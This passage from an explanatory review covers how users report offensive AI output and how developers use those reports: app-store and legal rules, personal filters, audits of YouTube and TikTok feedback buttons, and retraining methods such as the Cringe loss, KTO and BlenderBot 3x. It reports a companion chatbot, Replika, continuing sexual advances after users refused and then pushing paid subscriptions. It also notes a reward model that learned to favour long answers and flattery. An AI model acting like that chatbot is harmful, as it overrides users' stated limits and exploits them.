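The guidelines also recommend telling users how they will benefit, for example through more customised suggestions. This is good advice only if the promised benefit is real. If the company puts the flag into a personal filter, it can promise this employee fewer rude replies, but if it saves flags for retraining, it can say only that a later version may be better for everyone. If nobody reads the feedback form, a friendly message about better suggestions would be worse than an impersonal one, because it would persuade people to keep filling in the form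 for nothing.

The study can't show whether such a form reduces bad output, because the prototype wasn't connected to a working model and nobody tracked what a product team did with a complaint. It also can't show whether people would report more problems. The interviewers asked participants to report a problem, whereas real users have to notice one themselves and decide that reporting it is worth the trouble.

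Small usability tests are good at finding faults but poor at measuring them. If one user in five would overlook the thumbs, the chance that at least one of 13 participants would is $1-0.8^{13}$, or about 95%. But the researchers spread ten imagined problems over those 13 people, so only a few tried any particular one. With three people, the chance of seeing an equally common fault falls to 49%. The tests may therefore have missed weaknesses in how the form works for reporting offensive output.

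eBay also had a stake in the work. It funded two of the four researchers and employed the other two, and it edited the paper to protect confidential information. The academic researchers ran the user tests themselves, and the paper criticises eBay's prototype freely enough. The evaluators, however, all worked for eBay and the test users were all its customers, so the advice on wording may suit a shop better than an email assistant.

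### What developers must do with reports

Some developers must provide a reporting button. Google Play, the app store for Android phones, announced a rule on reporting in October 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023). Under the policy in Google's *AI-Generated Content*, apps that generate content with AI "must" let users report or flag offensive output without leaving the app. The policy uses weaker wording for what happens next, stating that developers "should" use the reports to inform filtering and moderation, and it doesn't require them to reply to the user.

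The policy covers chatbots and image generators, but Google says it does not mean to include productivity software in which AI only enhances something the app already did, for instance a mail program that proposes drafts. It therefore doesn't protect the employee with the rude reply. Gmail has a feedback option anyway, but another email app could leave one out without breaking the policy.

Google tests apps repeatedly after they enter its store. In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Aquino (2026), who heads trust and safety for the store, describes reviews of thousands of apps for safeguards against sexual images of people who haven't consented. Aquino also advises developers to use feedback and failed requests to tune their apps' safeguards. But the reviews Aquino describes check the safeguards themselves, so a developer could pass them while ignoring every user report.

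The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to monitor them after release by collecting, documenting and analysing relevant data throughout the system's life. Frik and colleagues suggest that user feedback could help companies meet this duty, but they do not claim that the law requires a feedback button.

The duty also does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and obligations for many high-risk systems will now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI used as a safety component in products already under EU safety law, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament. An assistant that suggests email replies would not normally count as high-risk, so the employee would gain little from this duty even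 then.

China came closest to requiring providers to change a model in response to a user's report. Its internet regulator published draft rules in April 2023, translated into English in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). If a provider discovered output that broke the rules, or a user reported it, the provider would have had to filter it and, within three months, prevent it from recurring through retraining or similar methods.

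That standard would have been hard to meet because a model's output varies. Suppose a retrained model still writes the forbidden reply once in a thousand attempts. A test of 3,000 fresh replies would have a $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%, chance of containing no example. The provider would need thousands of clean replies to be fairly confident that the rate was below one in a thousand, and even then it could not rule out the reply appearing again.

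The final version took effect on August 15, 2023 without the deadline. *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) lists the three-month retraining requirement among those that the government removed. Article 14 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) still requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating it, remove it, make corrections through measures "such as model optimization training", and report the matter to the authorities. The article covers illegal content, while the draft covered anything that failed to meet the rules' requirements, so a rude statement such as "It was terrible" would probably not fall under it.

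Article 15 of the final text is more helpful for ordinary complaints. Providers that serve the public in mainland China must set up an easy way to complain, publish their procedure and response times, deal with complaints promptly and tell people the outcome. Frik and colleagues' guidelines advise companies not to promise a personal response, which is understandable for a product with millions of users. But a provider can report the outcome without changing the model, and an employee who learns that the company removed or kept the suggestion at least knows that the report reached somebody.

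## Audits and trials of personal filters

A personal filter can respond to a flag long before the developer retrains the model. The evidence on whether such filters work comes mainly from video feeds, chatbots, image generators and companion apps rather than email.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest personal filter is a list of words and phrases chosen by the user. The software hides any output that contains one of them. The list works at once and needs no training, but it misses offensive remarks made in ordinary words, as Smart Reply's engineers noticed with "Leave me alone". It also hides harmless output. A user who blocks "terrible" after the episode with the supervisor will lose "I'm so sorry, that's terrible", which could be a good reply to bad news.

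A filter can instead use a classifier, a program that scores each output, say from 0 for harmless to 1 for almost certainly offensive. The developer trains it on many examples that people have labelled. The user only has to move a slider, and the software immediately hides everything above the chosen score. But all users share the same classifier, so they can choose how strict the filter is, not what it treats as offensive. If the labellers saw nothing wrong with jokes about accents, users can't hide those jokes without hiding much else.

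Another method is to store the user's past rejections and give them to the model as instructions. If the employee flags "It was terrible" and adds that the boss had asked about her own talk, the software can save a note like "Do not suggest harsh verdicts on a manager's work" and attach it to every later request. This takes effect with the next email and needs only the user's own flags, preferably with reasons. However, the model may fail to follow the note or apply it where it doesn't belong.

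The most elaborate filter is a model trained to take a description of the user as an extra input. The developer must first collect examples of what many different people accept and reject, and the training is slow, but after that a new user needs only a profile. The typical error is a wrong prediction about the person. For example, a model given the profile "aged 70, religious" may hide pictures that this particular 70-year-old would have enjoyed.

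### Lowering a threshold after flags

A slider can also move by itself, with each flag making the filter a little stricter. Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 suggestions for one user, of which 100 are inappropriate and 9,900 are fine. With invented but plausible numbers, the filter might do this:

| Hide scores above | Bad suggestions hidden | Bad suggestions shown | Good suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
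| 0.9 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 35 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 600 |
| 0.3 | 92 | 8 | 2,000 |

The threshold starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 with every flag. After two flags it is 0.7, and the filter hides 25 more bad suggestions and 130 more good ones than at 0.9, or about five good for each bad. The next two flags hide 30 more good suggestions for each bad one, and the two after that hide about 117. If one inappropriate reply cancels the benefit of fifty good ones, as in the earlier example of when to show a suggestion, the best of these thresholds is 0.5. Even at that threshold, nearly nine in ten of the hidden suggestions are good.

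This rule doesn't make the threshold stop at 0.5. Users can flag the bad suggestions they still see but not the good ones the filter has hidden, so the filter only gets stricter. Developers could correct this by letting users look through the hidden suggestions, or by slowly raising the threshold when no flags arrive.

For most people, the filter would get stricter very slowly because they would rarely flag anything. Users of Meta's BlenderBot 3 flagged at most 4 to 5% of its inappropriate messages. At 5%, the first flag would come after about 3,300 suggestions on average, because only 60 in 10,000 suggestions are bad and get past the original threshold. For somebody who flags everything, however, the filter could soon become too strict. The filter also wouldn't solve the employee's problem if the classifier scores only the reply and not the email it answers.

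### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

The largest field test of negative feedback, on YouTube's video recommendations, shows how much effect that feedback has when the system also learns from everything else a person does. The results can't predict how well a filter would work on generated text. YouTube selects from existing videos, so it can identify a video or channel and stop showing it. An assistant writes new text for each request, so if it is told not to write one insult, it can still write another that nobody has seen before.

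*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports a test of YouTube by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to groups. For all but one group, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or removal from the watch history. In a control group, the button did nothing. The remaining group had no extra button.

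Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that, in data from December 2021 to June 2022, 6,147 participants rejected at least one video, with an average of about five each. Mozilla paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube recommended afterwards. It classed a recommendation as "bad" if it was too similar to the rejected video. For example, someone who rejected a list of scary twist endings later got a list of scary opening scenes from the same channel. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and a machine-learning model estimated the similarity of the rest.

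Compared with the control group, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the bad recommendations, Mozilla found. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. These percentages are relative reductions:

$$\text{share prevented}=1-\frac{\text{bad rate with the signal}}{\text{bad rate in the control group}}$$

Tubefilter (2022), a news site about online video, reported a bad rate of 39% in the control group and 28% after removal from history. This is a relative reduction of 28%, close to Mozilla's figure. Tubefilter described the rates as shares of participants, but Mozilla's measure counts pairs of videos.

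The 39% is the rate among the pairs the assistants reviewed, not among all recommendations. Mozilla had chosen most of those pairs to cover the whole range from unlikely to very likely to be bad. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports a model estimate of about 2.3% for all recommendations in the control group. If "don't recommend channel" had the same relative effect there, it would reduce bad recommendations from 23 per thousand to about 13. Somebody who looks at hundreds of recommendations a week would still see several bad ones.

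Mozilla also found that convenience affects how much feedback people give. Participants with the extra button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, counting their use of YouTube's own controls, compared with 37 times for those without it. A few very active people made these averages unreliable, and the difference was statistically significant only after Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, which lowered the rates to 50 and 23.

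YouTube rejected the test's premise. Its spokesperson Elena Hernandez told Gizmodo that "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. In a longer statement, which 9to5Google reproduced, the company also said the report did not account for how YouTube's systems work.

The objection has some force. A person who rejects one horror video may be happy to watch others, and Mozilla acknowledged that one rejection should not necessarily suppress a topic for good. Participants could also keep watching similar videos, which would give YouTube a reason to recommend more. But "don't recommend channel" applies to a single channel, not a whole topic, and it didn't always work either. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, and the button reduced this to 0.1%. Some participants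 may have gone back to the channel through a search, though Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

### Simulated viewers on YouTube and TikTok

A second YouTube audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), ranked the buttons almost in reverse. It used simulated viewers instead of volunteers. Each automated account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheist criticism of religion or right-wing American politics, and then repeated one method for removing the topic 40 times. Clicking "not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's videos from the top of the homepage. Deleting videos from the watch history removed 77%, "don't recommend channel" 49% and disliking videos already watched 45%.

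In Liu and colleagues' audit, each simulated viewer repeatedly rejected one topic and did nothing to contradict those rejections, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected a few videos of any kind and continued to use YouTube as they pleased. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore closer to the most a button can do, and Mozilla's is closer to what people get in practice. The simulated test was also small, since each percentage for a topic and method came from only 50 recommendations, ten for each of five accounts.

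None of the methods significantly reduced how often the topic appeared in the recommendations beside a playing video. Mozilla had also found weaker effects there than on the homepage. It suggested that YouTube has less need for a viewer's feedback when it can base recommendations on the current video. Feedback could also have a weaker effect in email if the incoming message influences a suggested reply more than a preference the user stated last month.

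Blocking channels had a more basic limitation. Liu and colleagues found that the blocked channels almost disappeared from the homepage, but other channels on the same topic remained.

Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults who use YouTube and estimated that 44% were unaware of the "not interested" button and almost two-thirds were unaware of "don't recommend channel". Among those who knew about "not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. People evidently use a filter once they find it, so hiding it in a menu makes it much less useful.

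TikTok depends even more on inference from what people watch. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave several accounts the same viewing history in TikTok's mobile app, so that later differences between their feeds would come mainly from what each account did next. In one experiment, all the accounts had shown an interest in cooking. Cooking videos then made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that for an account that had never shown an interest in cooking.

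This strong effect didn't always last. In further tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the researchers let some accounts start watching the rejected topic again. They counted a topic as having returned if the account got significantly more videos on it than a matching account that continued to reject it. When accounts had only skipped the videos, cooking returned in all five runs, fitness in four and betting in two. Marking videos "Not Interested" gave more protection, although cooking and fitness still returned in two runs each.

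It is debatable whether this is a fault. A person who watches cooking videos again may have changed their mind. But someone trying to stop gambling might watch a betting video in a weak moment and still want the earlier instruction to stand. TikTok can't distinguish these cases by viewing time alone. A personal filter could ask the user whether a rejection should be permanent and, if so, ignore later behaviour until the user cancels the rejection.

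These audits may not describe feeds in late 2026. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reported in 2025 that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date. The YouTube data are four years old. The general problems, such as narrow blocks and behaviour that overrides a stated wish, have probably lasted longer than the exact percentages.

### Chatbots that remember preferences

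Unlike a video feed, a chatbot lets users explain in their own words what they reject and why. This helps only if the model follows the rejection later. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of preferences and questions, separated by unrelated conversation. For example, a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where a standard answer would include jazz clubs.

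After ten exchanges, most of the models, which dated from 2024, followed the preference less than 10% of the time. Reminding them to consider the user's earlier preferences helped greatly. On questions about restaurants, a reminder raised the rate from 7% to 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 50% to 98% for OpenAI's o1-preview. After 300 exchanges, the rate with a reminder was still 98% for o1-preview but only 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now obsolete. The results suggest that a filter should not only store a rejection but also remind the model of it when it is relevant.

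By 2026, recalling a user's preferences was no longer the main difficulty. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a memory file with about 150 facts about a user, five of them preferences such as a humorous tone, emojis or the nickname "Rambo". All ten could recall every preference. The models then wrote formal messages for the user, such as to a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. For example, a letter to the tax office might use bold type but not jokes.

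| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable ones applied when told to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

Personalisation produced inappropriate output that a model without the memory file would probably have avoided. One loan application began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" In another message, a model explained somebody's rental history in the style of a comedian. Robertson and colleagues had warned about this carry-over from one relationship to another.

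When told to apply only the preferences that suited the task, the models applied far fewer unsuitable ones and still applied about 85% or more of the suitable ones. Part of the problem was therefore how the software presented the memory to the model. A stored rejection should also include where it applies, as in "No harsh verdicts when writing to my manager."

Newer models have replaced all four in the table and may be more selective. Yoon and colleagues tested tone and style, not limits on offensive content, and left out borderline cases where people might disagree. A real filter would have to handle those cases, so an equally capable model could do worse in real use than in this test.

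### Image generators with limits for each user

For image generation, researchers have built the most elaborate kind of filter, a model that takes a user profile as input. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) observed that one standard can't suit everybody. A medical teacher needs accurate anatomy that an ordinary filter might block as explicit, while a parent may want much stricter limits for a child.

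The researchers invented 1,000 users, each with an age, gender, religion and state of physical and mental health, and had a language model infer what each user would want to avoid. For each sensitive subject, they generated a harmful picture and a safe version of it. The training data marked the safe picture as better if a user's profile banned the subject, and the harmful one as better if the profile allowed it. The researchers left the image generator unchanged and trained an additional component that adjusts its output to the user's profile. Each new user adds only 16 kilobytes of data, and generating a picture takes about 6% longer.

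The researchers tested the system on SDXL, a widely used image generator, with requests designed to produce harmful pictures. Automatic classifiers judged 58% of the original model's pictures inappropriate. The share was 39% with the most permissive of five test profiles and 9.6% with the strictest. With an existing safety method that treats all users alike, it was 46.5%. The strictest profile also somewhat lowered the pictures' scores on an automatic measure of attractiveness.

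Matching an individual's limits was harder than being strict. A language model rated 68% of pictures as within the limits in the user's profile, compared with 57% for the best alternative, which combined the existing safety method with rewriting each request to suit the user. For users not in the training data, the figures were 65% and 54%. About a third of the pictures therefore failed, which is too many for somebody who relies on the filter to avoid images of self-harm.

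An additional test on an older image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared profiles with different contents. When the profile contained only personal characteristics such as age and religion, 38% of pictures passed. With only an explicit list of banned and allowed subjects, 51% passed, and with both, 64%. A list that the user can read and correct was therefore more useful than a guess from the user's characteristics, though combining them worked best. Lei and colleagues recommend that real products prioritize settings that users choose, because guesses from demographic data can turn into stereotypes.

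All 1,000 users were simulated, so the experiment shows that a generator can follow invented limits but doesn't test whether it would satisfy real people. A language model that infers what a religious 60-year-old dislikes will tend to portray such people as more alike than they are. Real users also change their minds and make exceptions. The filter was weaker on harmful subjects missing from its training data, where 35% of the pictures were inappropriate, compared with 12% for subjects in the data. It might also miss a symbol or visual metaphor that isn't mentioned in the request's text.

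### Ratings and corrections in companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and their users have a strong reason to correct bad output because they expect to keep talking to the same character. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied what happened when users of one such app, Replika, tried to stop unwanted sexual messages. They collected 154,315 Google Play reviews from 2017 to 2023. A language model searched the negative reviews for complaints about sexual harassment, and people checked its selection, which left 800 complaints.

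In 85 of these, users described safety measures that had failed. Some had repeatedly downvoted messages without effect, and others had told the chatbot to stop. Replika also let users choose a relationship, such as friend, mentor or sibling. One person had selected "brother" to prevent flirting, but the chatbot flirted anyway. A relationship setting is a very simple user profile, and the model did not follow it in these cases.

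The 85 complaints can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people whose downvotes worked had no reason to write an angry review and the researchers excluded positive reviews. Complaints about harassment made up at most 3% of reviews in any month. But the study shows that the controls failed for some people after repeated attempts, and *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) likewise describes sexual advances that continued after clear refusals.

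The company's decisions seem to have mattered more than individual votes. Complaints rose around the time Replika's characters began sending selfies in 2022, and peaked when erotic selfies became available for male characters as well as female ones. They fell sharply after Italy's data protection authority stopped the app from using Italians' data and the company restricted sexual content. Press coverage at the time could have affected what people wrote, so the timing doesn't prove that these decisions caused the changes. A personal filter also won't work well if the product earns money from the messages it is supposed to block. In 93 reviews, users complained that the chatbot had started a romantic or sexual exchange and then asked them to pay for a subscription to continue.

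Fan, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, studied biased remarks instead of sexual ones. They analysed 77 social media posts and interviewed 20 experienced users of companion apps, who had tried to correct insults about women, gay and transgender people, disability, race, appearance or poverty. Nine had given the replies low ratings. Others had deleted part of the conversation, requested a new answer, written a better one themselves or changed the character's description. Eleven had reasoned with the chatbot as if teaching a child.

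The interviewees thought that deleting or regenerating a message usually helped only for a while. One believed that several low ratings could reduce offensive remarks but that a single rating would do little. When users gave instructions outside the role-play, the character often apologized quickly but might then return to its old views. Users had more confidence in explaining patiently and in changing the character's description. These are impressions from a few dedicated users, and nobody compared them with what the chatbot would have said without the correction.

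One user accidentally made a useful comparison. After many gentle conversations, the user's AI companion had become less likely to make discriminatory remarks, but the same character still made them to a new account. The user had in effect built a personal filter from conversation history that did not protect anyone else.

Such filters can burden the people who build them. Two interviewees argued with a chatbot for hours, failed to change it and felt worse afterwards. Another saw deleting a conversation as making a boyfriend forget months of shared memories. Dismissing a rude email suggestion takes a second or two, but a companion's insult can feel like a betrayal, and removing it may mean losing something the user values.

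### How far users should set their own limits

One argument for letting users set their own limits is that people are offended by different things. Fan and colleagues interviewed one person who didn't mind some prejudice from a character written as a playboy, because it fitted the part. The same remark may badly hurt another user. A developer that picks one standard for both will be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

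Another argument for asking people what they want is that it respects their autonomy. In Engadget's *YouTube's 'dislike' barely works, according to new study on recommendations*, Becca Ricks of Mozilla called inferring preferences from behaviour instead "a little bit of a paternalistic way to operate". The TikTok results support this criticism, since a person's viewing can override what they have said they want. But asking is an improvement only if the system then does what the person says.

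However, Fan and colleagues warned that developers could use such controls to pass their own responsibilities to users. People without the technical knowledge and emotional energy to use the controls would still be insulted. Nobody should have to vote down sexual harassment twenty times to make it stop. Developers can reasonably leave matters of taste to the user, but a product that insults people by default is defective even if a diligent user can fix it.

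Personal filters also need personal information. The profiles in the image experiment included religion and mental health. Even a short stored instruction can reveal a lot. For example, a request never to mention pregnancy may point to a recent loss. Yoon and colleagues cite research in which models brought up irrelevant sensitive facts from memory. A list of banned subjects kept on the user's device would reduce the risk, but the assistant would still have to read the list to follow it.

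The hardest objection to answer is that a user's settings can allow pictures that harm other people. Lei and colleagues want a "universal safety floor", a set of prohibitions that no user can switch off, for material such as images of child sexual abuse. Yet their system treats hate and harassment as matters of individual sensitivity, and its training rewards harmful pictures for users whose profiles allow them. This makes sense for a historian who wants to see old propaganda, but much less for someone who wants a picture to humiliate a classmate, because the classmate has not agreed to anything. Children's own settings are also a poor guide to what they should see, and 21 of the Replika reviewers said they were minors.

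YouTube's concern about echo chambers applies to strict filters. If the employee's assistant hides every unfavourable reply, it will suggest only "It was amazing!" and "Got it!", making honest criticism slightly harder to write. This seems a smaller danger than the harm to third parties, because the employee can still type their own opinion and relax the filter later.

Stricter limits are much easier to justify than looser ones. A developer can let people hide almost anything from themselves, as long as they can see what the filter removed. Before loosening a limit, the developer has to consider who else the output will reach. An employee may choose to see rude suggestions, but that choice doesn't justify the assistant sending one to the supervisor unasked.

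## Training experiments that use flagged output

Unlike a personal filter, retraining can make bad replies rarer for everyone, but the developer first has to turn votes and complaints into training examples.

### From a flag to a training example

When the employee flags "It was terrible", the developer has to store the supervisor's email with the reply. Otherwise, training would make the reply less likely in every context.

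The next step is to clean the conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software filters the conversations for privacy and safety, thins out near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample, so that a few popular characters don't dominate. Removing unsafe conversations keeps the model from imitating them, but it can also remove the best examples of what the model should not write. Meta also adds safety data that it collects internally.

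To label each example, the developer can then accept the user's verdict or pay reviewers to give their own. Reviewers often disagree, but this may matter less than expected. Nie and colleagues had three annotators say which of two replies was more engaging, then trained one reward model only on unanimous verdicts and another on the verdict of one annotator picked at random. On test examples where the annotators were unanimous, both models chose the preferred reply about 71% of the time, compared with 67% before training. Mistaken labels could do more damage when the labels record whether a reply is offensive, because there are far fewer examples to average out the errors.

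Few users vote at all, so developers train the reward model to predict how people would have voted on everything else. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the reply and $u(x,y)$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the score into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1 that the user would approve. If $s$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a flag, the binary classification loss is

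$$L=-\left[s\log p+(1-s)\log(1-p)\right],\qquad p=\sigma(u(x,y))$$

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimize the average loss. The loss for the flagged reply is 2.30 if the model gives it a 90% chance of approval, and 0.11 if the model gives it a 10% chance.

A reward model trained this way learns to reward anything that correlates with a vote, even if it doesn't improve the reply. Nie and colleagues found that users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so their model learned to score long answers above useful questions. Users also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. The researchers decided that the model's predictions were unsuitable as a direct training target, and used them only to help choose which replies to train on.

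Reward models also go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained one on annotators' choices up to September 2024. It predicted 72.5% of the choices in September's batch but only 57.2% in October's, where random guessing would get 50%. Training on the new batch restored most of the accuracy, so the developer has to keep collecting labels.

### Making a bad reply less likely

Training on a good reply is straightforward, because the software only has to raise the probability of each word in the reply. When it lowers the probability of a bad reply, that probability has to go to other replies, which could be just as bad. Some popular methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), avoid this problem by training on pairs of a better and a worse reply to the same message, but a flag supplies only the worse reply.

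Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, get around this by letting the model suggest its own alternatives. At each position in the bad reply, the software takes the words that the model currently considers most likely, leaves out the bad reply's word and draws one of the others. If $s^-$ is the model's raw score for the word in the bad reply and $s^+$ is its score for the alternative, the loss at that position is

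$$L_{\text{Cringe}}=\log\left(1+e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right)$$

Suppose that after "It was", the model gives "terrible" a score of 3 and the alternative "interesting" a score of 2. The loss is 1.31. If training lowers the score for "terrible" to 1 and raises the score for "interesting" to 4, the loss falls to 0.05. The software multiplies this loss by a weight $\alpha$ and adds it to the usual loss for good replies, so a larger $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on avoiding bad ones.

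The method applies the same penalty to "It" and "was", although neither word is a problem. It can also choose "awful" as the alternative to "terrible", and training then makes "awful" more likely. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on a model that can already propose reasonable words. They reduce the problem by repeating the process. The trained model writes new replies, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the model trains on those too.

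In the safety test, the researchers gave a small chatbot abusive messages from Wikipedia discussions. A classifier rated 59.4% of its replies safe before this training, 94.5% after one round and 99.9% after the repeated version. The chatbot's replies in ordinary conversation did not get worse. The classifier that scored the final test had also labelled the new replies during training, which probably inflated the result, although the method also did better on a different automatic check. The labels came from existing datasets, and the researchers assumed nobody had deliberately mislabelled anything.

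The other method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, comes from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. They based it on the psychologists' theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

So $r$ is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. In the form that *SLIME* (2026) gives, the loss for each example is

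$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\left[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\right] & \text{if the reply is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if the reply is bad}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_0$ is the reference point, an estimate of how far the model has moved overall from the original. It stops the model from scoring well by changing everything at once. $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights for good and bad examples. For example, if $z_0$ is 0, the other settings are 1, and the original model wrote "It was terrible" in answer to 4% of such emails, the loss starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.2 if training cuts the probability to 1%, and rises to 0.8 if training raises it to 16%.

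The weights matter a great deal when flags are rare. Users of Meta's BlenderBot 3 liked 51,338 messages and flagged 2,272 as inappropriate. If a developer used KTO on those votes with equal weights, the likes would have about 23 times the total weight of the flags. Ethayarajh and colleagues usually recommend giving good examples slightly more total weight, but they suggest favouring bad examples when the aim is to prevent toxic output. To do that here, a developer would have to give each flag more weight than 23 likes. Mistaken flags would get the same weight, and crowdworkers had disagreed with almost half of all the flags.

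KTO also largely ignores examples that conflict sharply with everything else the model has learned, so a single flag has little effect on a reply that the other data strongly favors. This helps when the flag was accidental, but it could also prevent the model from learning from a fair complaint by someone hurt by a common phrase.

KTO matched or beat DPO in tests on models of up to 30 billion parameters, even after the researchers discarded most of the good examples. But in the main comparison, GPT-4 gave one verdict covering helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, so the result doesn't show how much KTO reduces offensive output.

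### BlenderBot 3x

In 2023, Xu and colleagues retrained BlenderBot 3 on real users' feedback to create BlenderBot 3x, the most complete early test of this approach. The public BlenderBot 3 chatbot had collected about 353,000 conversations and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. Around 30% of participants had provoked the bot or sent it toxic messages.

The researchers trained a reward model to tell good messages from bad ones and had it label the chatbot's past messages. They then used the Cringe loss to make good messages more likely and bad ones less likely. They repeated this twice with new messages from the improved model. Crowdworkers judged each version's replies in 213 ordinary conversations:

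| Version | Good | Off topic | Nonsensical | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| After one round | 88.7% | 1.3% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| After two rounds | 90.9% | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| After three rounds (BlenderBot 3x) | 94.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The share of good replies rose by 9.1 percentage points, mostly because the chatbot made more sense and kept to the subject. The drop in inappropriate replies accounts for only 0.9 points of that rise. The inappropriate share fell by about two-thirds, but with so few conversations, that may reflect only a handful of replies. Members of the public who tried both versions flagged 0.15% of the old version's messages as inappropriate and 0.07% of the new version's, which is encouraging but also based on very few flags.

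That test left out conversations in which people had provoked the bot. The evidence on those comes from a version with 3 billion parameters, rather than the full 175 billion. The researchers continued real conversations with several differently trained models and had an automatic safety classifier judge the replies. The table shows the two extremes, conversations with no earlier safety violations and the most hostile ones. The last column is the share of replies that the reward model rated good.

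| Training of the smaller model | Unsafe, ordinary conversations | Unsafe, most hostile conversations | Rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8% | 35.8% | 83.3% |
| Good and bad labels from the reward model | 2.2% | 40.2% | 90.4% |
| The same, plus unsafe replies as bad examples | 2.0% | 35.2% | 71.3% |
| The same labels, plus one stock safe reply | 0% | 0.6% | 39.7% |
| The same labels, plus varied safe replies and lessons on when to use them | 0% | 0.4% | 90.4% |

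Training on good and bad labels improved the chatbot overall but did not make it safer. The small increases in unsafe replies could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues suggested that the reward model's labels reflected many qualities besides safety, and that some of the messages it had labelled good were unsafe. For example, a funny, fluent insult could easily be labelled good.

Adding unsafe replies as bad examples didn't work either. The model often became incoherent, probably because it had learned what not to write about a sensitive subject but not what to write instead. So the researchers added safe replies that suggested talking about something else. When every such reply was the same sentence, the model used it far too often, even in harmless conversations. It did much better when the replies mentioned the subject being discussed and the training data also included harmless conversations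 in which changing the subject was the wrong answer.

For the employee's email assistant, this suggests that a flag is more useful with a replacement reply. A flag on "It was terrible" marks a reply to avoid, but a replacement such as "Thanks for sharing, could we talk about it tomorrow?" gives the model an example of what to write to a supervisor whose talk was bad.

### Users' votes and paid labels

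The users did not teach BlenderBot 3x by themselves. The researchers had 94,428 votes from users and 22,928 labels from crowdworkers, and they added existing datasets of safe and unsafe messages. They trained reward models on different combinations and tested how often each one was right:

| Training data | Good or bad | Safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' votes without unreliable users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
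| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and reliable users' votes | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' labels, users' votes and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Adding the users' votes to the crowdworkers' labels made the reward model slightly better at recognising good messages and somewhat worse at recognising unsafe ones. The safety datasets made the largest difference to safety. A reward model trained on only 1,931 crowdworker labels was more accurate than one trained on all the users' votes. That comparison slightly favours the crowdworkers' labels, because crowdworkers also decided the right answers for the good-or-bad test.

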